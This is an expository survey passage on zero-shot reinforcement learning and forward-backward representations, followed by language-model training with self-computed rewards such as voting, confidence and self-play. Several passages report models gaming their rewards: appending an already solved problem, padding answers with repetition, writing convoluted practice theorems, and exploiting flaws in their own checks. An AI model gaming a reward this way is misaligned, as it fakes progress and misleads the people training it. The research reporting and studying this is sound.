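Once someone names a task, an agent can reuse its policy, stored experience, world model or skills. It can also reuse a representation that turns any reward into a policy. The options differ mainly in how much work is left:

| What the agent keeps | Work left once the task is named |
|---|---|
| Policy | Practise the task and adjust the policy |
| Stored experience | Label the stored steps with task rewards and train a new policy on them |
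| World model | Plan, or train a new policy, inside the model |
| Skills | Train a second policy to choose among them |
| Forward-backward representation | Compute one average over labelled states, then act |

A world model can be used for very different tasks, but *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out that it needs a lot of planning for each new reward.

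### Stored experience

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) reused only the data from exploration. In its procedure, ExORL, an agent first explores without a task reward. A program then gives each stored step the reward it would have earned on the named task, and a new policy trains on the labelled steps without acting in the environment. If the task is to reach cell 9 of the ten-cell world, each stored step that arrives there gets 1 and every other step gets 0. The same data can be labelled again for another task.

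A common problem in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed data, is that the value function may overestimate actions the data do not contain, and the policy then chooses them. Specialised algorithms guard against this, but Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary off-policy algorithms matched or beat them when trained on exploratory data. They concluded that generating good data matters as much as improving the algorithm. Relabelling cannot make up for missing experience, because if the agent never visited cell 9, every label is 0.

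### Choosing among skills

A higher-level policy can use skills as its actions. Every few steps it observes the state and picks a code *z*. The frozen skill policy acts with that code until the next pick, and the higher-level policy learns from the task reward collected during those steps.

Suppose the ten-cell agent has one skill for walking left and another for walking right. The higher-level policy may then need only one or two choices, instead of six, to get from cell 3 to cell 9. But it can never light the lamp, because neither skill includes the press action. Touati and colleagues note that skills can speed up later learning but perform poorly without heavy fine-tuning.

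### The successor measure

A representation that works for any reward has to separate what the agent's actions lead to from what those outcomes are worth. The successor measure describes the first part. For a policy π, it is the expected number of future visits to each state after an action, with later visits counting for less:

*M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σ γᵗ Pr(*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*′ | *s*₀ = *s*, *a*₀ = *a*, π), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

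Peter Dayan introduced this idea in 1993 for worlds with a finite number of states.

A smaller example world has three cells in a row, numbered 0 to 2. The agent can move left or right, and the discount factor is 0.5. The agent starts in cell 1, moves left once and then always moves right. It visits cells 0, 1 and 2, then stays in cell 2 because the wall blocks it. Its discounted visits, starting after the first move, are 1 for cell 0, 0.5 for cell 1 and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 for cell 2.

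The expected return from an action is these visits multiplied by the rewards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′), summed over all states *s*′.

If each step in cell 2 earns a reward of 3, moving left first is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A new reward changes only *r*, so the agent can reuse *M* to evaluate the same policy on another task. To find the best policy for that task, it also needs the successor measures of other policies.

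### Successor features

An agent can't list its visits to every state when the states are camera images or joint angles. Successor features instead describe each state with a short list of numbers, φ(*s*), and predict the discounted sum of those numbers. For each code *z*, the agent learns a policy that aims to maximise the reward φ(*s*) · *z*. When someone names a task, the program finds the *z* for which φ(*s*) · *z* best fits the task reward. If the fit is exact and training was perfect, the policy for that *z* is optimal.

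The result depends on the features. With a robot's horizontal coordinates as features, the reward can only increase steadily in some direction, so it cannot mark a target in the middle of a maze. Touati and colleagues also describe a ring of *n* cells in which two features are enough to reach any target:

φ(*s*) = (cos(2π*s*/*n*), sin(2π*s*/*n*)).

For a target cell *g*, the code *z* = φ(*g*) gives a reward of cos(2π(*s* − *g*)/*n*), which is highest at the target and decreases on both sides.

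### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that learns the features and their long-term predictions together. It approximates the successor measure as a product of two networks:

*M*^π_z(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′) ρ(*s*′),

where π_z is the policy for code *z* and ρ(*s*′) is the share of the training data that state *s*′ makes up. The forward network *F* represents the future after an action, and the backward network *B* represents the ways of reaching a state. Both produce lists of *d* numbers. In each state, the policy takes the action with the largest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

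Training needs no task reward and repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a code *z*, a stored step from *s* to *s*′ with action *a*, and an unrelated stored state *s*⁺.
2. The policy for *z* chooses an action *a*′ in *s*′.
3. The program moves *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺) towards γ*F*(*s*′, *a*′, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺), because the future after one step is a discounted part of the future now.
4. It also raises *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′), because *s*′ really did follow.
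5. If actions are continuous, a separate policy network learns to choose those with a large *F* · *z*.

According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), step 3 enforces consistency with the Bellman equation and step 4 anchors the result to transitions that occurred.

When someone names a reward, the program computes

*z*ᵣ = average of *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*) over states from the training data.

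Putting the factorisation into the formula for *Q* gives *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*ᵣ) · *z*ᵣ. The policy for *z*ᵣ therefore always takes the action with the highest return according to its own *Q*-values, which makes it optimal. To reach a single state *g*, the agent can use *z* = *B*(*g*). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that without this link between rewards and policies, the agent might need a search that takes a lot of computation to find the right policy.

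### A worked example

In the three-cell world, let *B* be (1, 0, 0) for cell 0, (0, 1, 0) for cell 1 and (0, 0, 1) for cell 2, and let each cell make up a third of the data. *F* is then three times the list of discounted visits. If cell 2 earns 3 and the others earn 0, then

*z* = (0 × *B*(0) + 0 × *B*(1) + 3 × *B*(2))/3 = (0, 0, 1).

The table shows how the agent chooses its action in cell 1 for this task and for one that also involves a penalty:

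| Reward | *z* | *F* for left | *F* for right | *F* · *z*, left | *F* · *z*, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in cell 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 6) | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 in cell 0, −3 in cell 2 | (1, 0, −1) | (6, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 3) | 6 | −1.5 |

The agent goes right for the first task and left for the second, with no training in between. *F* differs between the rows because the agent's later movements depend on the task.

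Touati and Ollivier combined goals in the same way. In mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in *Ms. Pac-Man*, subtracting the *B* of forbidden places from the *B* of a target made the agent detour around those places to reach the target. Adding the *B* of two targets made it go to the nearer one. A goal-conditioned policy trained only to reach single states cannot perform such tasks afterwards.

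### The error left by a small representation

Suppose now that *B* gives each cell only two numbers, (1, 0) for cell 0 and (0, 1) for both cell 1 and cell 2. A reward of 3 in cell 1 alone gives *z* = (0, 1), and so does a reward of 3 in cell 2 alone, so the agent behaves identically on the two tasks. A reward of 3 in cell 1 and −3 in cell 2 gives *z* = (0, 0), the same as no reward.

Touati and Ollivier saw the first kind of error in a four-room maze. With *d* = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal, while the values were much sharper with *d* = 75. They expect small representations to preserve long-range structure and blur local detail. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, about 100 numbers were enough for the agent to navigate from screen images, although *B* received only the player's position. Limiting *B* to position makes learning easier but restricts the agent to rewards that depend on position.

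They also proved that if the average error in the factorisation is at most ε, the policy's return is within 3ε‖*r*‖/(1 − γ) of the best possible, where ‖*r*‖ is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99, that is 300ε‖*r*‖.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that if rewards can depend on actions as well as states, an exact representation needs *d* to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The ten-cell world, with 34 states and three actions, needs 102 numbers, and a world with continuous states needs infinitely many. With a smaller *d*, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. This does not contradict Touati and Ollivier's bound, because that bound grows with the size of the reward.

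### Tests and a simpler version

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features from ten sources on 13 tasks, using a maze and three simulated robots. The ExORL data came from three exploration methods. For the robot tasks, the program received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, so "zero-shot" again means only that it did not practise the task. As a baseline, they trained TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, separately for each task on the same data with rewards. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of TD3's score, and the best successor features averaged 74%. All the environments were deterministic.

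Training can also fail to converge, because *F* and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues trained the networks for 100,000 steps in a world with three states and three actions, and still found errors in the predicted visits. They therefore proposed one-step FB, which learns only the successor measure of the policy that collected the data. Given a reward, it chooses the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. In the three-cell world, an agent that moves at random reaches cell 2 sooner after going right from cell 1 than after going left, so even these values favour the better action for reaching cell 2. On tasks that need several rounds of policy improvement, they can favour the wrong action.

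One-step FB learned its own, easier target almost exactly in the three-state world. Across ten sets of tasks, it scored 1.4 times as high as the original on average. Most of the gain in points came from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. The score for a two-legged walker fell slightly, from 400 to 379.

### Meta Motivo

A humanoid that moves at random mostly falls over, so reward-free exploration gives it little useful data. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) added recordings of people to forward-backward training in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their model, Meta Motivo, used 8,902 clips totalling about 29 hours from the motion-capture collection AMASS. The clips record body positions but not the forces that produced them, and they have no task labels.

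The program gives each clip a code by averaging *B* over its states. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the clip's states from those the policy visits with the same code. The policy maximises *F* · *z* and also receives a reward for states that the discriminator misclassifies as human. The policy trained for 30 million steps in a simulator.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 45 rewards, such as moving in a given direction or raising the arms, on 50 poses and on 990 motions it had not seen in training:

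| Method | Average reward score | Poses reached | New motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Planning with the true simulator (MPPI) | 178.5 | 73% | not tested |
| One policy for all goals (Goal-TD3) | not tested | 44% | 91% |
| Earlier skill method using the same clips (ASE) | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
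| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |

The top row uses TD3 for rewards and poses, and PHC, a motion-tracking method, for motions. The smaller Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to compute its code and act for 300 steps, while the planner needed at least 30 minutes. Meta Motivo's scores varied widely between rewards. It reached 97% of TD3's score on one movement task, but 3% or less on two tasks that involved rotating the body.

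Fifty people also compared videos of the smaller Meta Motivo model and TD3. They judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of reward tasks and TD3 more human-like in 4%. This is unsurprising, since Meta Motivo's training rewarded resemblance to people.

The behaviour is hard to credit to reward-free interaction alone, because the recordings influenced which movements the policy practised and therefore what data it collected. Larger motion collections improved tracking when the network was also larger, and the model performed poorly on movements unlike those in the recordings, such as movements on the ground. But both reward and tracking scores fell when Tirinzoni and colleagues removed *F* · *z* from the policy's objective and kept the discriminator, so the reward-free part did contribute.

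### BFM-Zero

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 controllable joints. They used LAFAN1, a set of 40 motion recordings of several minutes each, adapted to the robot's body. They also added hand-designed penalties for unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. BFM-Zero's training was therefore even further from reward-free than Meta Motivo's.

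All training took place in simulation. To prepare the policy for the real world, the program varied masses and friction, pushed the robot and added sensor noise. The policy received only what the robot's sensors can measure, along with a short history, while the networks that evaluated it received the full simulated state.

Li and colleagues compared BFM-Zero with an idealised version that had full information and faced no such variation. BFM-Zero did 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on reward tasks. The drop on reward tasks was partly due to the small random sample of states used to compute *z*. For one reward, a few of these samples produced very poor behaviour. BFM-Zero's scores changed by less than 7% in a different simulator.

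Without further training, the physical robot followed walking, dancing and fighting motions, moved between poses and responded to rewards for speed, wrist height or hip height. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. After a hard push it took several quick steps and returned to its pose, and after being pulled to the ground it stood up again. These demonstrations covered a few selected tasks, with no success rates and no comparison with another method on the same robot. *OMG* (2026) observes that such models work close to the level of individual movements, so they still need another system to turn a spoken command into a motion.

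### Learning from camera images

Both humanoid models receive body measurements instead of images, and neither can handle objects. Sun and colleagues investigated why successor methods do much worse with images by studying HILP, which bases its successor features on learned distances between states. With images, HILP still estimated immediate rewards well but estimated long-term value poorly. Its image network focused on parts of the picture that had little to do with the robot's movement.

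Their method, SRCP, trains the image network separately. It finds the pixels that most affect the value estimate, hides the rest, and trains the network to predict the next representation and guess the action from what remains. SRCP also uses a more flexible policy network, which can represent several different good actions in the same state. These are average zero-shot scores on four tasks per robot, using data from four exploration methods:

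| Robot | Forward-backward | HILP | SRCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 115 | 238 | 453 |
| Four-legged robot | 183 | 232 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 184 | 454 | 543 |
| Robot arm | 40 | 32 | 41 |

Simpler changes also helped in some cases. Successor features from a model that predicts the next state scored 401 with the walker. On half-cheetah data collected with random network distillation, SRCP scored 602, barely above HILP's 599.

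### Adapting after a zero-shot start

The computed *z* may not be the best code, even if the model has already learned a suitable behaviour. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for adding a step that searches the learned policies for a better one.

Li and colleagues did this with BFM-Zero after attaching a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso. Starting from the code for standing on one leg, the program tried many nearby codes, kept the best and sampled new ones around them. The robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds with the original code, but stood on one leg for more than 15 seconds with the new one. A similar search over a sequence of codes reduced the error in a leaping motion by about 29% when the friction of the ground had changed. Neither search changed the networks' weights.

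If no code works well enough, the agent can learn a correction. Touati and Ollivier suggest estimating the return as *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*ᵣ) · *z*ᵣ + *q*(*s*, *a*), where *q* starts at zero and is learned from task rewards. The agent then begins with its zero-shot behaviour and can improve beyond what *F* and *B* represent. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning was also efficient when it started from one-step FB policies.

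These methods all treat pretraining and the named task as separate phases. Meinert and colleagues set a harder goal, which is for an agent to acquire knowledge without a task reward and apply it later in the same uninterrupted lifetime, while continuing to learn.

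## Language models that compute their own reward

A language model can train on rewards that it computes itself, for example by checking whether its answers to a question agree with one another. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that rewards computed from the model's own outputs at first raised its mathematics scores about as much as rewards based on correct answers. But when training continued on thousands of problems, the scores fell with every such reward they tried. Rewards that depend on something outside the model, such as human-written text or the result of running a program, look more promising.

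### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the probability the network gives to each possible token. The environment adds the chosen token to the text. The reward usually comes only at the end, so it gives no direct evidence about which tokens helped.

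Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The program samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one and computes its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four responses earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the first three each have an advantage of 0.58 and the last has −1.73. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the update makes the tokens of the first three responses more likely and those of the last less likely. GRPO limits the size of each change, as PPO does, but needs no value function.

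Normally *r* is 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise, which makes it a task reward. The methods below mostly keep the algorithm but replace the answer key.

### Agreement with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the answer key with a vote. In Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), a response earns

*r* = 1 if its answer is the most common one among the model's samples, and 0 otherwise.

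Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" eight times, giving 102 five times, 112 twice and 92 once. The five responses with 102, the most common answer, earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If 112 had been the most common answer, the responses with that wrong answer would have earned 1 instead.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of a benchmark without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The models came from the Qwen family, developed by Alibaba, and the Llama family, developed by Meta. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after training:

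| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others. The trained model could do better than a majority vote among the original model's answers, because the votes became more accurate during training.

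*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The first is bad luck in a small sample. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among three samples is wrong 35% of the time. Taking more samples reduces this risk. The second is that the model's most probable answer is wrong, in which case taking more samples makes a wrong result more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the second problem by using an external tool to verify responses, so that a wrong answer can lose the vote even when it is the most common.

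### Confidence and low entropy

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead rewards the model for being confident about each token. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from giving all *V* tokens in its vocabulary the same probability:

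*r* = average over the response of [−(1/*V*) Σ ln(*V p*ⱼ)],

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j* and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a reward of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43.

A closely related reward is low entropy:

*r* = −(average entropy of the next-token probabilities).

In the same example, the reward rises from −1.39 nats for equal probabilities to −0.94 for the uneven ones. Both formulas reverse the sign of a curiosity reward by rewarding the model for writing text it finds predictable, much as surprise minimisation rewards an agent for being in familiar states.

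Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with GRPO using correct answers, and also tested both models on code:

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

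Intuitor did slightly worse on mathematics but better on code, which was not part of either model's reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole response, not only its final answer, encourages reasoning that transfers to other tasks.

The reward was easy to game when a frozen copy of the original model computed it. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the confidence score, but responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' test, computing the reward with the current version of the model being trained prevented this.

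He et al. found that the formula used to measure a model's confidence determines how the reward fails. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. If each token has a probability of 0.9, two tokens score 0.81 and ten score 0.35, so the model learned to give very short answers. Entropy rewards instead favour a low average entropy per token, which the model can achieve by padding. Ten tokens with an entropy of 1 bit each average 1 bit, but adding 90 repeated tokens with zero entropy reduces the average to 0.1 bits. Models trained on entropy rewards filled their responses with repetition, a textual version of the dark room. Majority voting and self-certainty failed more slowly.

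### Sharpening and collapse

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do essentially the same thing, which is to strengthen preferences the model already has. They call this sharpening. For majority voting with a penalty of strength β on changing the policy, the best policy after one round would raise the probability *p* of the majority answer to

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

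With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. But if the majority answer never changes and its probability keeps growing, the model eventually gives that answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

They checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. This sharpening can still raise scores, because a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time scores higher if it learns to give it every time. It can also help with other problems. In one test, the model improved on two other benchmarks even though nearly all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong.

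In the main test, the same model trained by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. He and colleagues varied the number of samples, the size of the updates and other settings, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did not. This helps explain why TTRL did so well on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

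Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems matters. Some of a network's parameters affect the answers to all problems, for example by making one answer slightly more likely everywhere. A random push in that direction changes a few majority votes, and those votes then reinforce the push. With *N* problems, each problem's own preference gets only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared tendency gets a signal from all of them. In a simplified model with two possible answers, collapse begins at roughly

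*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*),

where δ is the size of the first random push and λ is how strongly the problems are linked. *G* measures how much the push can grow before the model settles on its answers. If the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, *G* is about 0.51. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is then about 900 problems, and doubling λ reduces it to about 220. If the model starts with more than 79% confidence in all its answers, it does not collapse however many problems there are.

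Ding also tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for keeping the answers balanced did not prevent the loss of accuracy, because the network collapsed in another shared direction.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found that the final answer's tokens cause most of the collapse, although they make up little of the response. Its method masks those tokens during the update, so that training changes only the reasoning. Training stayed stable for ten passes through the data, while accuracy under ordinary majority voting fell to almost zero. The failures that He and colleagues reported may therefore not extend to every way of using the model's own judgement.

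The time a model took to collapse was also useful for predicting how much it would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more. Measuring the time to collapse used less than a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary training and required no answer key.

### Random rewards

If these methods only strengthen existing abilities, a reward with no information in it might work too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing with random rewards.

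Shao and colleagues base their explanation on the limit that GRPO places on each update. If a token's probability can grow by at most 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore favour what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, even when it cannot run the code, and does better that way. When the model was trained with uninformative or wrong rewards, the share of its responses that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

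Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave reliable gains.

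Some of the apparent gains may come from poor measurement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most reported starting scores well below the models' official or standardised scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. The prompt format can greatly lower a starting score. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.2% on GSM8K because it produced nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Intuitor raised the score to 71.1%, but much of that gain must have come from learning to respond in the expected way.

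Memorised tests and the update limit do not explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains in Llama models, and calculated that the bias from the limit was too small to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their responses are wrong, so fewer wrong responses can be rewarded by accident.

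Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that suggestion with two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained further on selected, higher-quality data. Both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards and were then tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. With responses generated by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With responses generated by the earlier version, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 respectively. Both versions trained on the same number of wrong responses, so that number cannot account for the difference between them.

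In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics, the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. A gain from a self-computed reward is therefore more convincing if random rewards fail in the same experiment. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison, and random rewards led to collapse while Intuitor improved steadily.

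### Rewards from ordinary text

Ordinary text contains its own answer key, because the next word is always there to check. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, use this to train a model as follows:

1. The program shows the model the beginning of a text.
2. The model writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction of what comes next.
3. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the text and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.
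4. GRPO updates the model.

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that another company had already trained to reason. They trained it on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest remaining tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%. The model also improved from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. After further training with correct answers, it scored 58.3% on a set of reasoning problems, while the original model scored 52.7% after the same further training. The method could in principle use any text, but these results come from training on mathematics.

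*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that rewarding next-token predictions only when they match the text exactly is too strict for ordinary language. After "She poured the tea into a", both "cup" and "mug" are sensible, but only the word in the text earns a reward.

RLP, from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, gives partial credit. The model writes a thought *c* before the next token *x*, and earns

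*r* = log *p*(*x* | earlier text, *c*) − log *p̄*(*x* | earlier text),

where *p̄* is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that does not write a thought. If the thought raises the probability of "mug" from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit. If it lowers the probability to 0.125, the reward is −1 bit. The model can earn a reward even if "cup" remains its first choice.

A model cannot increase this reward by writing predictable text, as it can with a confidence reward, because the token it must predict comes from the training data. The reward also avoids the noisy-television problem. Thinking cannot help the model guess a random password in a document, so once its ordinary prediction is as good as possible, thinking about the password brings no reward on average.

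Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP and compared it with a copy given ordinary next-token training on the same amount of text. The average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0 with RLP and to 30.9 with ordinary training. After both models received the same further training with examples and correct answers, the RLP model still scored higher, at 42.5 against 39.9. With a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3. But that model's score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6 to 57.2 before rising to 75.0 with further training.

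### Models that write their own problems

A language model can write its own problems instead of relying on human-written ones. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, a language model proposed tasks for a robot. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes problems about computer programs and then solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment validates each proposed task and establishes its correct answer before the model tries to solve it. Running the code provides this outside check.

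R-Zero also has one role that writes problems and another that solves them, but it has no such check. The solver learns from majority votes among its own answers. According to He and colleagues, the problem-writer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident. A problem scores highly if five of the solver's ten answers agree, which might also happen because the problem is badly worded and has no single answer. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's problems stopped varying in useful ways early in training, around the time the solver stopped improving. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this.

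*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examined which outside checks matter most. The researchers had one role, the problem-writer, write short programs and another, the solver, predict their outputs. When they stopped filtering out programs that failed to run properly, training collapsed irreversibly, whichever rewards they used. Giving the problem-writer accurate rewards even sped up the collapse if the solver was still learning from its own judgements.

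Checking answers does not ensure that the practice problems are useful, either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs automatically. One copy of the model tried to prove 3,323 theorems from an existing collection, and another wrote simpler, related theorems for it to practise on. When the problem-writer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it learned to write long, convoluted theorems that did not help the solver prove the originals. More than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B".

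Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model to judge the practice problems. The problem-writer's reward became

*r* = (1 − success rate) × quality score,

with no reward for problems that were impossible or among the easiest 30%. A problem solved in two of eight attempts, with a quality score of 0.8, earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. After 200 rounds, the system had solved more of the 3,323 theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters could solve in four attempts each. The smaller model had made up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then, so the comparison does not show that it was the better prover. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained without practice problems, and a fitted curve suggests that self-play would eventually solve about 7% more. People still contributed more than the Lean checker, since they supplied the original theorems and revised the judge's instructions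 after looking at its mistakes.

He and colleagues also tried letting a model check its own work on a task where checking is much easier than solving, which was to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. At first the model learned to exploit mistakes in its own checking, but the checks then became more accurate and its real success rate kept rising. Self-checking worked considerably better than an entropy reward.

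### Novelty bonuses for reasoning

Even a perfect checker can only reward correct answers that the model produces. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that language models explore mainly through random choices of individual tokens, which may rarely add up to a new line of reasoning. Training with checked answers can still bring out rare correct ones. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the models already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before.

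Researchers have therefore adapted the novelty bonuses used in games. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for responses that the model itself finds unlikely:

total reward = *r* + min(|*r*|/κ, α*B*), where *B* = −(average log-probability of the response's tokens).

Here *r* is the task reward, α scales the bonus and κ limits it. If a correct answer earns 1 and κ is 3, an unusual correct solution can earn at most 1.33. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, however unusual it is. Without this limit, random gibberish would earn a large reward, because it is also very unlikely.

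Other methods measure novelty differently. *Count Counts* (2025) uses approximate visit counts and reports better results than strong alternatives on mathematics and on writing database queries. *ExTra* (2026) converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that random network distillation has also been adapted to reasoning. In CDE, at least, the task reward still sets the direction of learning, while the bonus encourages the model to find more than one way to earn that reward.

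## Behaviours reported, and comparisons with animals and people

Behaviour is easiest to trace to a task-independent reward when the agent receives no other reward. For their 2018 survey, Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in an unusually wide range of environments.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a simulated ant, a juggling task, two-player *Pong* and a maze with and without a television. In the main tests, the agents worked from the screen image and earned reward only for prediction errors. The researchers used the game scores to see what the agents had learned, not to train them.

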